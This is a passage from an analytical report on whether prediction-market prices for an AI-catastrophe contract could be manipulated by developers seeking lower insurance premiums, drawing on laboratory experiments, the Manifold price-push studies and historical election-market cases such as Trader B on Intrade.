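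The robot manipulator had to sell its purchases before the round ended, and those sales helped push the price back down. A developer that wanted a low premium would instead keep its position for as long as the premium depended on the price.

Traders with no stake outside the market can also mislead one another to make a better trade later. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied this in markets run by scoring rules, a family that includes the logarithmic rule. They found that markets were more accurate when participants had to trade in a fixed order. That may help in designing an automated market maker, but it doesn't show how accurate the market would be if a trader's main profit came from outside it.

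### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues set out to give manipulation its best chance. They kept the tickets worth 100 or nothing, the eight traders and the clues that were right two times in three. They let traders create new tickets by locking up 100 units as collateral, as on a real exchange. And they changed the manipulator in four ways:

- She knew for certain what the ticket was worth.
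- She had 1,200 units of cash, against 300 for each ordinary trader, and so held a third of all the money.
- She worked alone, which removed the free-rider problem.
- Her trading gains and losses didn't count towards her pay, which depended only on how wrong the forecasters were.

The forecasters could also express degrees of belief by dividing 100 units between the two outcomes, under a payment rule that rewarded an honest division. A manipulator earned $12.50 in a period if the forecasters put everything on the wrong outcome and $6.25 if they split evenly. The traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active but not when. Deck and colleagues gave the manipulator role to four people who had traded in an earlier session, including its top earner. The ordinary traders were all new.

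Deck and colleagues measured success by the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight clues, which is 1 when the two move in lockstep and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 in the ordinary market, 0.59 in a second market where traders had extra cash but nobody was manipulating the price, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators.

The forecasters did no better. In the markets without manipulators, their average investments had tracked the best estimate fairly well, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.64. In the manipulation session, people who had forecast or traded before did about as well as random guessing. New forecasters did worse. Their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so doing the opposite would have made money. The new forecasters tended to follow the price, while people with forecasting experience had learned to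 move slightly against it.

Manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods they were active, while ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. Since one side's loss is the other's gain, a manipulator made about 216 units a period, or 18% on her cash. This contradicts the idea that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders, but the manipulator was the best-informed trader in this market. She could buy cheap tickets that she knew would pay 100 and still leave the price confusing.

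The damage is greater than the manipulator's share of the money alone would suggest. If a trader with a third of the money acts as if an event with a 94% chance were impossible, the formula of Smart and colleagues puts the price at about 63. If the true chance is 6% and the trader acts as if the event were certain, the price would be about 37, so an observer could still tell the two cases apart. But the formula assumes that the other traders are right on average, and these students were not. Without a manipulator, tickets traded at about 61 on average when they were worthless and 71 when they were worth 100, a gap small enough to erase easily.

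The largest weakness is that Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind. Each correlation comes from 20 periods with the same eight traders, so a slow or confused group could produce a low correlation even without manipulation. That may have happened in the manipulation session. In the four periods when no manipulator was active, the best estimate was 6 once and 80 or more three times, yet the average price was between 56 and 63 in all four. Perhaps the traders had stopped trusting prices because a manipulator might be present, or perhaps this group would have done badly in any market, and a single session can't show which.

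The manipulators made prices less extreme. The average price was about 8 points from 50 when a manipulator was active and about 16 points from it otherwise. Their tactics followed no obvious pattern. In the last four periods, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one kept it flat. These distortions were enough to ruin the forecasts, because a forecaster loses money whenever the price is uninformative. A developer has a harder task. It needs to keep the price low, since random errors would raise its premium as often as they lowered it.

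### Reading the bids and offers

In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the bids and offers in the order book remained useful even when manipulators were trading. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and offers, partly because in about half of their periods they mainly accepted what others had posted. Most bids and offers therefore came from ordinary traders and still reflected those traders' clues. When a manipulator was active, offers to sell outnumbered bids by an average of 4.0 if the ticket was worthless and 1.9 if it was worth 100. The average prices in the two cases were 55 and 59, a difference that could be due to chance. The five forecasters who earned the most had relied on the balance of bids and offers, while the five who earned the least had followed the price.

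An official could not replace the price with this balance without first knowing whether someone was manipulating the market. In periods without a manipulator, offers outnumbered bids by 1.9 when the ticket was *worthless*. The same reading meant the opposite when there was a manipulator. Trading volume gives a clue, since there were about 26 trades in a period with a manipulator and 16 in a period without one, but in a real market volume also jumps when there is news.

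In the markets that Oprea and colleagues ran, manipulators bid higher when they wanted a high price and offered to sell for less when they wanted a low one. The effect was stronger in the bids and offers than in the prices of completed trades. Even so, forecasters who saw the bids and offers as well as the prices did better than those who saw only prices. Tila and Porter suggest that the price history hides the attempt at manipulation. A forecaster who sees a trader repeatedly bid above everyone else can discount those bids, which isn't possible with only a list of prices.

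The manipulators in both findings had no special reason to disguise their bids and offers. An offer costs nothing until someone accepts it. If a premium depended on the balance of the order book, a developer could post large offers slightly above the market price and make selling interest look strong at little expense. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit forecasters who trust the bids and offers, but we can't tell from their experiment.

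### When officials suspect manipulation

Even an accurate price does no good if the people who should act on it don't believe it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested this with a market that works well when no one manipulates it. They replaced the single asset with three contracts, one for each possible state of the world, and only the contract for the true state would pay. Each of eight traders could rule out one wrong state, and together they could identify the right one. Four "managers" then saw the prices of all completed trades and voted on a policy.

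A manager gained 400 if the chosen policy matched the true state and lost 400 if it did not. Keeping the status quo paid a safe 100, so a manager who wanted only to maximize her average payoff should have voted for a policy whenever she was more than 62.5% sure it matched. In about half the periods, two traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 if the managers chose the policy for a particular wrong state and lost 400 if the managers chose either of the other two policies. In seven sessions, everyone learned at the start of each period whether manipulators were present. In seven others, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

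| Manipulators present? | Managers knew? | Highest-priced contract was correct | Votes that followed the price | Correct policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 58% | 43% |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone, because nobody was manipulating the market. The state with the highest price was the correct one 95% of the time, and a manager who always followed that price would have earned 374 on average. The votes managers cast were worth only 237. Most of the loss came from the 15% of votes that went to wrong policies, each of which lost 400 instead of earning 400. Another 13% went to the status quo, compared with 2% when managers knew there were no manipulators.

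With manipulators present, prices became less reliable but still had some value. Managers would have earned more than the safe 100 by always following the highest price, but their actual votes were worth less than 100 because many of them voted for a policy that the market had ranked lower. Large price gaps were still good evidence. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, the policy with the highest price was the right one in 25 of 28 manipulated markets. Managers who didn't know whether manipulators were present would also have beaten the safe 100 by always following the price. They would have earned 242 across all their periods, with and without manipulators. Fourteen periods of feedback did not noticeably improve their voting.

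The manipulators found it easier to obscure the truth than to make a false answer look true. They bought the false contract heavily but usually couldn't push its price above that of the true one. Even so, they misled some managers. When everyone knew that manipulators were present, managers adopted the manipulators' preferred policy in 21% of markets and the other wrong policy in only 5%.

Choo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu that compared markets with group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead. The markets were more accurate, but participants and outside observers trusted the groups more. Officials choosing between Trout's expert survey and a catastrophe market might likewise prefer the experts, even if the market gave better estimates.

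If a formula tied premiums to the market price, it would apply that price however little anyone trusted it, so officials could not ignore a good price case by case, as the managers did. Suspicion of manipulation could still do harm by leading officials to reject the formula, or to suspend it after a price fall that looked odd. This could happen even if developers had not manipulated anything.

### Which manipulator looks most like a developer?

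In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, a manipulator began a round with cash and tickets worth about 300 and could earn a bonus of at most 200, so trading losses were a serious concern for her. The developer in the earlier example had far less reason to worry about them, because it expected to lose $41,000 on its trades and could save $100 million on its premium.

By that measure, the closest match is the manipulator in Deck and colleagues' experiment, who could ignore her trading losses. Next are the manipulators in Choo and colleagues' experiment, whose holdings were worth 250 at the start of a period and whose payoff differed by 1,400 depending on whether the managers chose the correct policy or the false one. Manipulators also did the most damage in these two experiments. The experiments in which they did little damage are a poor guide to a trader with so much at stake outside the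 market.

The free-rider problem probably wouldn't protect the government much either. Several developers would benefit from the same low price, so each would prefer that its rivals did the selling. In the laboratory, the bonus was small enough that a manipulator could lose money by acting alone, but a developer that saved $100 million could pay the whole cost itself and still come out ahead, even if its rivals saved money too.

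In other respects, a developer would find manipulation harder than the manipulator in Deck and colleagues' experiment did. That manipulator wanted the forecasters to be wrong and only she knew the right answer, so the other traders couldn't tell whether she was pushing the price up or down. Everyone would know that a developer wants a low price. In the 2006 experiment, the other traders knew the direction of the manipulation and offset it, but those manipulators had modest bonuses and bore their own losses. A catastrophe market would face a manipulator whose direction is known but who can afford to ignore her losses, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

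None of these experiments involves an event as unlikely as an AI catastrophe, either. The students traded assets whose possible values were all quite likely, had clues of known reliability, and learned the true value within minutes. Prices that should have been near 0 or 100 drifted towards the middle even without manipulators. An error of that size would be much larger than a price of 2 cents, so the laboratory results can't show how far a developer could push such a price.

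## Do artificial price shocks in real betting markets fade?

Traders in real betting markets choose to take part, bet on real events and have weeks rather than minutes to react. Several economists have moved prices in such markets solely to test whether they would return to their earlier levels.

To test whether artificial price shocks fade, researchers need shocks that are made at random. Suppose the price of a catastrophe contract falls from 2 cents to 1.5 cents after a large sale and is still there a month later. Other traders may have failed to correct a manipulated price, or the seller may have known something reassuring and the price was right to fall. Telling these apart requires knowing where the price would have gone without the sale. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) examined suspected attacks on American election markets in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, and concede that they were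 only "outside observers" who could not know the traders' motives. A list of suspected attacks also probably includes too many failed ones, because a price that plunges and jumps straight back looks like manipulation, while one that slips and stays down looks like a response to news.

If an experimenter chooses her trades at random, they can't reflect any news. News still moves individual prices, but on average it affects the markets she traded in and the markets she left alone equally. With enough markets, the remaining difference in price between the two groups is the effect of her trades.

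### Bets at the racetrack

The economist Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses at racetracks and then cancelled them (*Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, 1998). He compared each horse with a similar one at similar odds that he had not bet on.

Racetrack bets go into a common pool that the winners share, so a horse's odds depend on its share of the money. If $2,000 of a $20,000 pool is on one horse, the crowd is in effect giving it a 10% chance. A $500 bet raises that to about 12%, and cancelling the bet brings it back to 10% unless other people have bet differently in the meantime. Camerer placed and cancelled bets to test whether they would. His bets drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and could have been chance. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled after about 12 minutes, and the effect was gone within about 20.

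In a working paper with the same title, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information. Two years later he thought that some had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. The second explanation is less reassuring, because the two groups might not be the same size in another market.

A large early bet at a racetrack is also weak evidence of inside information. Rhode and Strumpf point out that someone with inside information about a horse should wait until the last moment, because his winnings shrink if others follow his bet. A trader who buys an event contract locks in the price, so he doesn't have this reason to wait. And Camerer took his money back, whereas a developer that wanted a low premium all year would leave its money in the market.

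### Eleven trades on the 2000 election

Rhode and Strumpf traded on the Iowa Electronic Markets and left most of their money in the market. The University of Iowa runs this small real-money exchange, which has a limit of $500 per person. About a thousand people traded there on the 2000 presidential election. Starting 110 days before the vote, one of the two economists made 11 trades roughly ten days apart, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back. He traded in the late evening, when few people were watching, so that the price changes would have a good chance of lasting. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money that changed hands in those markets.

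The exchange offered two kinds of contract on the election. One paid $1 if a candidate won the most votes, and the other paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. Good news for a candidate should raise both prices. So if other traders mistook an artificial price change in one market for inside information, the price in the other market should have moved too. If no other traders noticed the change, it should have lasted, and the price in the other market should have stayed the same.

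On average, the trades made to push the price moved it by 4% in the intended direction within half an hour. Half of the change was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. The other price hardly moved. Both results suggest that traders were watching and weren't fooled.

Some price shocks lasted longer. When the economist traded in both markets at once, as a real insider would, the effect persisted for about a day. The later trades moved the price by 8%, and half of that change remained five hours later. This surprised Rhode and Strumpf, because the market was much bigger by then and presumably more closely watched. They suspect that the newcomers were easier to fool. Some traders were certainly confused. On election night, the contract on George W. Bush rose to nearly a dollar when the television networks announced that he had won the Electoral College, although it paid only if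 he won the popular vote, which he was about to lose.

Eleven trades are enough to show that most of a price shock fades quickly, but not that all of it does. The winner contracts moved about 2.5 cents after a trade, while their price ranged over 3.8 cents on an ordinary day. If half a cent of the shock had lasted a month, it would have been impossible to distinguish from price changes caused by other events in the campaign.

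### Pushing 817 markets

Detecting small effects that last requires hundreds of markets, which Rasooly and Rozzi found on Manifold, a website where users create their own prediction markets. Users trade in a currency called mana, which cost $1 per 100 units at the time. They couldn't convert it back to dollars, but they could donate it to charity at the same rate. They evidently cared about its value. When Manifold announced that it would cut the donation rate to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week.

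Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first, they bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the price by five percentage points. In the second, they bought enough "no" contracts to lower it by five points, and in the third they did nothing. They made one trade in each market in the first two groups. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, then once more after 60 days.

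The two groups of markets that received artificial price shocks started ten points apart. In the plan they published beforehand, Rasooly and Rozzi guessed that the gap would shrink to about three points in a week, but it was still 7.5 points by then.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups | 95% confidence interval | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | | 0% |
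| 1 week | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days, markets still open | 5.9 points | 3.6 to 8.1 | 41% |

Other traders did most of their correcting in the first week, as the model in the same paper predicts. The later figures are less certain because two months of news had scattered the prices, but even the low end of the last interval is more than a third of the original gap. The result doesn't seem to come from pushes in one market affecting prices in another, because the one-week gap stayed the same when Rasooly and Rozzi dropped 74 markets that might have been related to others.

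A developer would only want to push the price down. A week after Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices down by five points in some markets, those prices were still 3.1 points lower than in the markets they left alone. The gap was 2.4 points after 30 days and, in markets still open, 2.6 points after 60 days, about half the original push. Upward pushes lasted somewhat better, although the difference after a week could easily be chance.

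How quickly a push fades matters a great deal for a premium that depends on an average price. If the government had averaged the price over those 60 days, the average would have included roughly 70% of a typical push on Manifold. It would have included at most 1% of a push that faded as fast as the typical one in Iowa.

### Which markets recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi had expected some markets to be harder to move than others. They compared the price gap that remained after one week in markets that scored high and low on several characteristics.

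| Characteristic | Push undone where there was more of it | Push undone where there was less | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people give probabilities without betting money. If a betting market's question also appears on Metaculus, traders can check the market price against an outside estimate and don't have to treat the price itself as evidence. This might help less with an AI catastrophe contract than with an election contract, because published estimates of the danger differ so widely that few prices would look obviously wrong.

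All five comparisons go in the expected direction, but only one is statistically significant at the 5% level. The characteristics also overlap, because busy markets tend to have many traders and comments, and Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign any of them at random. Adding traders to a quiet market therefore might not make it recover like a busy one. No group of markets recovered completely. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of the push remained after a week.

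The first row of the table may explain much of the result. When Rasooly and Rozzi planned a second experiment, they found that only 104 of the 556 pushed markets had seen any trading in the 24 hours before the push. In the others, a price could stay wrong for days because nobody was looking at it. Rhode and Strumpf could use their second contract to separate inattention from persuasion, but the Manifold experiment had no equivalent check. Still, inattention can't be the whole explanation, because half of the push remained after a week even in the markets where people had been trading.

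### With real dollars

Traders on Manifold might have corrected prices more eagerly if their profits had been real money. In September 2024 Manifold announced a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, less a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Sweepcash markets. They pushed prices by four points instead of five because their first results were already circulating and they worried that a series of five-point jumps would give them away. They spent $15.72 per market on average and never more than $175.

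The two groups started eight points apart. The gap was 5.9 points after one day, 5.2 after three days and 4.6 after six. Manifold then closed the Sweepcash markets, and only 89 of them had a price for the seventh day, when the gap was 3.5 points. The estimates are rough because there were so few markets, and the true six-day gap could plausibly have been between about 2 and 7.5 points.

Real money made no obvious difference to how much of the push traders undid. Among markets with some trading on the day before the push, they undid 43% with Sweepcash and 51% with mana. Overall, they undid 42% in six days in this Sweepcash experiment and 25% in a week in the first experiment, which used mana. That comparison overstates the effect of real money because the Sweepcash markets were busier.

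### The reward for correcting a price

Real money may have made no difference because so little was at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded from the main experiment any market that would have cost more than 200 mana ($2) to push, and the average market had 27 traders. In a market that starts at 50%, someone who completely undoes a $2 push can expect to earn about 10 cents, which on Manifold would go to charity. Undoing the average Sweepcash push would have earned about 60 cents. Few people would research a forecast, or even check it, for that amount.

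If a developer moved the price in a serious catastrophe market, the reward for correcting it could be thousands or millions of times larger than on Manifold. This is the biggest reason to doubt that the Manifold results carry over, and it favours Hanson's argument, which depends on profits attracting informed traders. Rasooly and Rozzi expect price shocks to last longer in valuable markets, but nobody has tested this.

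Manifold's traders also had no particular reason to suspect a manipulator, whereas traders in a catastrophe market would know that developers want a low price. In Hanson and Oprea's model, other traders offset only the manipulation they expect, so an unexpected price push on Manifold should have lasted longer than an expected one.

But the experiments may also understate the danger. Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once, whereas a developer could watch the price and sell again whenever it recovered. In the average Manifold market, restoring the full shock after a week would have required moving the price by only another 1.25 points.

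### Contracts near zero

None of the Manifold markets had a price as low as a catastrophe contract's. A price of 2% can't fall by five points. The automated market maker also makes it very expensive to push any price close to zero, so the $2 limit removed most of the markets near 0% or 100%.

A fall from 2% to 1% is small in percentage points, only a fifth of the push that Rasooly and Rozzi used, but it roughly doubles the odds against the event, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1. That is about the same proportional change in odds as a fall from 50% to 33%. How quickly traders would correct it may depend on whether they think in percentage points or in odds, and we can't learn that from an experiment with prices in the middle of the range.

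Correcting a price is also riskier when the price is near zero. A trader who thinks a contract priced at 45% should be at 50% expects to win her bet half the time, while a buyer of catastrophe contracts expects to lose her stake almost every time.

Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded questions that would not be settled by the end of 2025, about two years after the study began, because they suspected that questions with distant settlement dates would be easier to manipulate. This rule would have excluded a contract on a catastrophe in the next decade, but not one on a catastrophe in the next year.

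The sampled Manifold markets resemble a catastrophe market in one way, since some of the same people would probably trade in both. Artificial intelligence was the most common topic in the sample, with 103 markets, and many Manifold users were interested in the rationalist and effective altruist movements, where people have argued about AI risk for years.

### Why a small push might last longer

Rasooly and Rozzi think that their pushes may have lasted because a move of five points was small enough to be believable.

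A second reason follows from how the automated market maker sets prices. To push a price twice as far, a manipulator has to buy about twice as many contracts, and the average error per contract is also twice as large. The total profit from moving the price back is therefore about four times as large. If checking a price takes a trader an hour, she may ignore a small error but trade on a large one.

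A developer could exploit this by selling a little at a time, since even a price drop of a tenth of a cent would save it millions of dollars a year.

The idea that small pushes last longer than large ones is still a guess, because every push in the main experiment was five points. The evidence from the Iowa trades is mixed. The late trades moved the price most and their effect faded slowly, but trades in the winner contract alone also moved the price a lot, and other traders reversed that change within about five hours. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest repeating their experiment with pushes of different sizes.

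### The larger exchanges

Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment of this kind on Polymarket or Kalshi by the end of 2026. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that it would be expensive, and that few markets had a lot of money in them when they wrote. The second obstacle has shrunk as stakes have grown since the $500 limit in Iowa. Smart and colleagues mention a platform that says it can handle single trades of up to $100 million.

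Research on the new exchanges has instead relied on trades that people made for their own reasons. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses Polymarket data from before and after a rule change, but it studies a different problem, in which traders distort the price that settles a contract. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a more relevant finding by Ng and colleagues that, on several platforms, the price tended to keep rising after large traders bought more than they sold.

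Large traders may be better informed, in which case the price is adjusting to their information. But the same pattern would appear if others copied large trades, informed or not, and then a developer's sales could push the price down further than its own money would. An experimenter could tell which explanation is right by making large trades at random, but this would cost far more than the $2 that was enough on Manifold.

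## What do suspected manipulations of election and other markets show?

Experimenters have pushed prices with small sums. Suspected manipulators have risked much more, in one case nearly $7 million, and some may have kept trying to move prices for weeks, as an AI developer might. But their trades were not randomized, so it is harder to tell what the price would have been without them, and their motives are often hidden.

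### Party money in New York

Between 1880 and 1944, New Yorkers openly placed election bets in hotels and around Wall Street. Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 daily odds from newspapers, covering 52 races for president, governor and mayor. In 1916, the busiest year, bettors wagered $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives also bet, and around 1900 newspapers printed bettors' names and stakes. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a fund for betting.

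Democrats and Republicans each accused the other party of betting to make its candidate look stronger. In 1916 Democrats alleged that money was going to Wall Street to worsen the odds on Woodrow Wilson and influence farmers upstate. One Democrat claimed that farmers were afraid to vote for Wilson in case he lost and people found out. In 1926 the Republican candidate for governor complained that his opponent's backers were using election bets as propaganda.

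Rhode and Strumpf find that the suspected attacks moved the odds, which returned close to their earlier level within days. The odds also forecast well, with the eventual winner ahead in about four-fifths of the quotes, excluding even-money bets. In very close races, though, slight favourites tended to lose. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that parties may have overpaid to turn a narrow underdog into the front-runner. But the pattern could be due to chance, and it is missing from the mayoral races, where Tammany should have had the most influence.

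Even when everyone knew who had placed a bet, the reason could be unclear. In 1900 the Tammany leader Richard Croker bet publicly on William Jennings Bryan against his own preferences. He may have wanted to improve Bryan's odds, but people also expected politicians to back their party's candidate out of loyalty.

Less evidence is available about the markets on Berlin's 1999 state election. The economists Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel reported evidence of manipulation in two of these markets, and argued that under certain conditions manipulation weakens the case for using such markets in place of opinion polls. Strobel also writes in *On Manipulation in Information Aggregation Markets* that prediction markets have forecast well but that some show signs of manipulation.

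### Two attacks on the Bush contract

Rhode and Strumpf had much better data for 2004, when more than $15 million changed hands in the presidential election market on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. On the afternoon of October 15, the contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. TradeSports confirmed that one investor's trades had caused the fall. A writer at National Review Online alleged that someone was trying to swing the election to John Kerry. A month earlier, the price had dropped 13 points in 14 minutes.

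Other traders corrected both prices quickly. Three minutes after the October attack ended, the price was no longer measurably lower than before the attack. The same recovery took about 45 minutes after the September attack. The October seller would have lost more than 10% of his money if he had bought his contracts back immediately.

He had put in only about $20,000, however, and a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, which covered the episode, cost about $200,000. If he wanted publicity, he got it for much less than an advertisement would have cost. A developer whose premium depends on the market price would need that price to stay low. A 44-point fall that lasts three minutes lowers the month's average price by about 0.003 points.

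### Trader B on Intrade

Someone held a price steady on Intrade, another Irish exchange, during the 2012 election. Bettors there wagered more than $230 million on the election, less than a tenth of the $2.6 billion that the campaigns spent, so influencing the market was cheap by political standards.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed Intrade's record of every trade in its market on who would win the presidency. The record gives an account number for each buyer and seller but no names. The holder of one of the 6,300 accounts, whom they call Trader B, bought contracts on Mitt Romney, sold contracts on Barack Obama and almost never bet the other way. He supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over two years, and a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks. Trader B lost $6,882,186 when Obama won.

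In the last few months of the campaign, Obama's contract traded 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair, a larger exchange in London, than on Intrade. The gap was most striking on Election Day. At about 3:30 p.m., Intrade had standing orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Intrade quoted prices out of 100 and a winning contract paid $10, so these orders tied up about $200,000.

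The orders put a floor under Romney's price and a ceiling over Obama's. Anyone who disagreed could trade against them, but the price would move only after other traders had taken every contract on offer. Sethi thinks a market has to be manipulated this way. A burst of buying produces a spike that others can profit from reversing, as in 2004, whereas a large standing order keeps the price from moving. About 73% of Trader B's volume came from orders that he posted and others accepted.

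As results came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair but barely moved on Intrade. Trader B spent more than $375,000 in the 90 minutes after 7:30 p.m. keeping Obama's Intrade price from rising. He withdrew at about 9 p.m., as the polls closed in Colorado, and Obama's price on Intrade jumped to the Betfair level. About an hour later he returned with orders that supported Romney at a much lower price, and the two prices separated again.

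This sequence is strong evidence that Trader B caused the gap that evening, but the evidence that he caused it in earlier months is weaker. He placed half of his bets in about the last six days before the market closed, so his position was smaller during most of the campaign. Intrade's prices had also leaned towards the Republican, John McCain, in 2008. Sethi wrote just after the 2012 election that he had seen signs of manipulation the day before the vote but none earlier, and he attributed the longer-lasting gap to the difficulty of trading across exchanges.

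A price ceiling on a catastrophe contract would be more expensive for a developer to maintain than Trader B's ceiling was. At a price of 70, Trader B put up $3 for every $7 that an opponent had to spend. To offer a million catastrophe contracts at 1 cent, a developer would have to lock up $990,000, and an opponent could buy them all for $10,000.

### Why the gap stayed open

When the same contract trades at two prices, traders should arbitrage the difference by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) gives an example from October 3, 2012, when a trader could pay 19.6 cents on Betfair for a contract that paid $1 if Romney won, and sell the same contract for 29.8 cents on Intrade. The trader would make 10.2 cents before costs, whoever won the election.

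But the exchanges were separate companies, and neither counted money held at the other as collateral, so she needed 19.6 cents at Betfair and 70.2 cents at Intrade, or nearly 90 cents for each contract. If Romney won, Betfair would take up to 5% of her 80.4 cents of winnings, which could cut her profit to about 6 cents. She also had to convert dollars to pounds and accept the risk that the pound would move. Either exchange might also fail to pay her, which was a real risk given that Intrade stopped all trading in March 2013.

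Rothschild and Pennock placed more than $3,000 of trades to check that the quoted prices were genuine, and found profits of 1% to 5% after costs. They suggest that the risks and fees deterred small investors, and that large investors thought a one-time profit of perhaps tens of thousands of dollars was too small to pursue.

Slow deposits were a further obstacle on Election Day. According to *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* (Wiblin, 2012), Americans could deposit money only by bank transfer, which took at least two days. People elsewhere could use a card, but only for $2,000 in the first month and $5,000 after that. At 7:30 p.m., just over $100,000 would have broken through the ceiling on Obama's price, but that money already had to be in an Intrade account. Wiblin and some colleagues did bet on both exchanges and made about $500 each.

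Slow transfers don't explain a gap that lasted for months, as Wiblin admits, because someone could have sent a large sum to Intrade in advance. At least one trader had money ready. Trader D, the most profitable account in Rothschild and Sethi's data, had up to $2.1 million at risk, mostly on Obama, and made $867,059. Half of its bets came in roughly the last 14 hours.

The outcome was therefore partly what Hanson would expect, since the suspected manipulator lost a fortune to people who bet against him. But the chance to win his money did not attract enough of them to correct the price while the votes were still coming in.

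### Belief, hedging or manipulation?

Trader B may simply have thought that Romney would win. Betting on only one side is not a sign of manipulation, since 87% of Intrade's traders in this market did the same. But Betfair offered better odds. At October 3 prices, a $1,000 bet on Romney would have paid about $5,100 there if he won, compared with $3,400 on Intrade. Rothschild and Sethi grant that Betfair was harder to use, especially for Americans, so they do not rule out honest belief. Sethi finds Trader B's standing orders harder to explain. Anyone with fresher news could have traded against them, and a bettor trying to make money would not have left them up for hours on election night.

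Trader B's bets could also have been insurance. In 2004, false exit polls suggested that Bush would lose, and his contract fell from about 55 to 30 while stock futures fell by 1%. An investor who stood to lose if a Republican victory raised share prices could have bought Romney contracts to cover the loss. But the link between Republican prospects and share prices seems to have disappeared by 2012. Obama's price fell from about 71 to 65 on the night of the first debate, which he was widely thought to have lost, yet stock futures slipped slightly instead of rising. They edged up when he won the election. The 2012 evidence also counts against the idea that Trader B was moving Intrade's price to profit in the stock market. He could still have been insuring against something narrower, such as a fall in one company's shares.

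The remaining possible motive is political, since a respectable price for Romney might have kept donors giving and supporters voting. Trader B withdrew as the polls closed in Colorado, which Rothschild and Sethi describe as the last swing state to close its polls, so the timing fits this motive. His return an hour later fits less well, because there was little voting left to influence. A reader of Sethi's blog suggested that Trader B withdrew because the networks had just called Pennsylvania for Obama, but Sethi replied that the price had started to move a few minutes before the call.

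Political manipulation explains more of this behaviour than the other motives do, but a stubborn and careless Romney supporter could have done much the same. The size of the loss doesn't show which explanation is right either. If Trader B paid about 30 cents each for contracts worth 20 to 25 cents, his expected loss was between a sixth and a third of his stake, or roughly $1.1 million to $2.3 million, and he lost the rest because Romney lost.

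Sethi was not very worried by the episode. People noticed the odd prices within hours, and his first post about them quickly reached the 160,000 followers of the journalist Chris Hayes. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that Trader B achieved any political aim, because a manipulator who wants to influence opinion has to avoid detection. But detection would do little to help a government whose premium formula still used the distorted price.

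### The Trump bets of 2024

A similar pattern appeared on Polymarket twelve years later. By mid-October 2024, four accounts held more than 41 million contracts on Donald Trump, worth nearly $26 million, according to Fortune (2024). The political strategist Tom Bonier told the magazine he believed there was "a coordinated effort to change the perception of this race". A few days later, Polymarket's price implied a 59.3% chance of a Trump win, while the forecasters at 538 put it at 51% (Axios, *What's behind Trump's big lead in prediction markets*, 2024).

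The bets turned out to come from one person, who said he was betting on what he believed. Trump won, so the bettor received $41 million if he kept all 41 million contracts.

A single loss is weak evidence that Trader B was a manipulator, and a single win is weak evidence that the Polymarket bettor was honest. Suppose that a well-informed bettor would have won the Polymarket bet 65% of the time and that a manipulator with no special knowledge would have won it half the time. The win then raises the odds that the bettor was well informed by a factor of only 1.3. His explanation deserves some weight, but a manipulator would have given the same one.

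Other forecasts could not settle whether the bets had distorted the price. The market could have been right to disagree with 538's statistical forecast, and Betfair's price for the election was not necessarily independent of Polymarket's. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the election and found that Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of price discovery, a measure of where new information enters prices first. When one exchange leads, a price pushed up there can spread to the others, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the price is right. Kalshi told Axios that professionals who saw mispriced odds had placed big bets on Kamala Harris, as we would expect if Trump's price was too high.

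### Small markets in 2026

In smaller markets, a trader can move the price a long way with little money. Early in 2026, an account called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 on Matt Mahan, a candidate for governor of California, and his implied probability on Polymarket rose to 96% while he was polling at about 4%. These figures come from the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026), which credits Bloomberg for part of its account. Other traders gradually brought the price down, but by then the *New York Post* and other outlets had reported a surge of support for Mahan.

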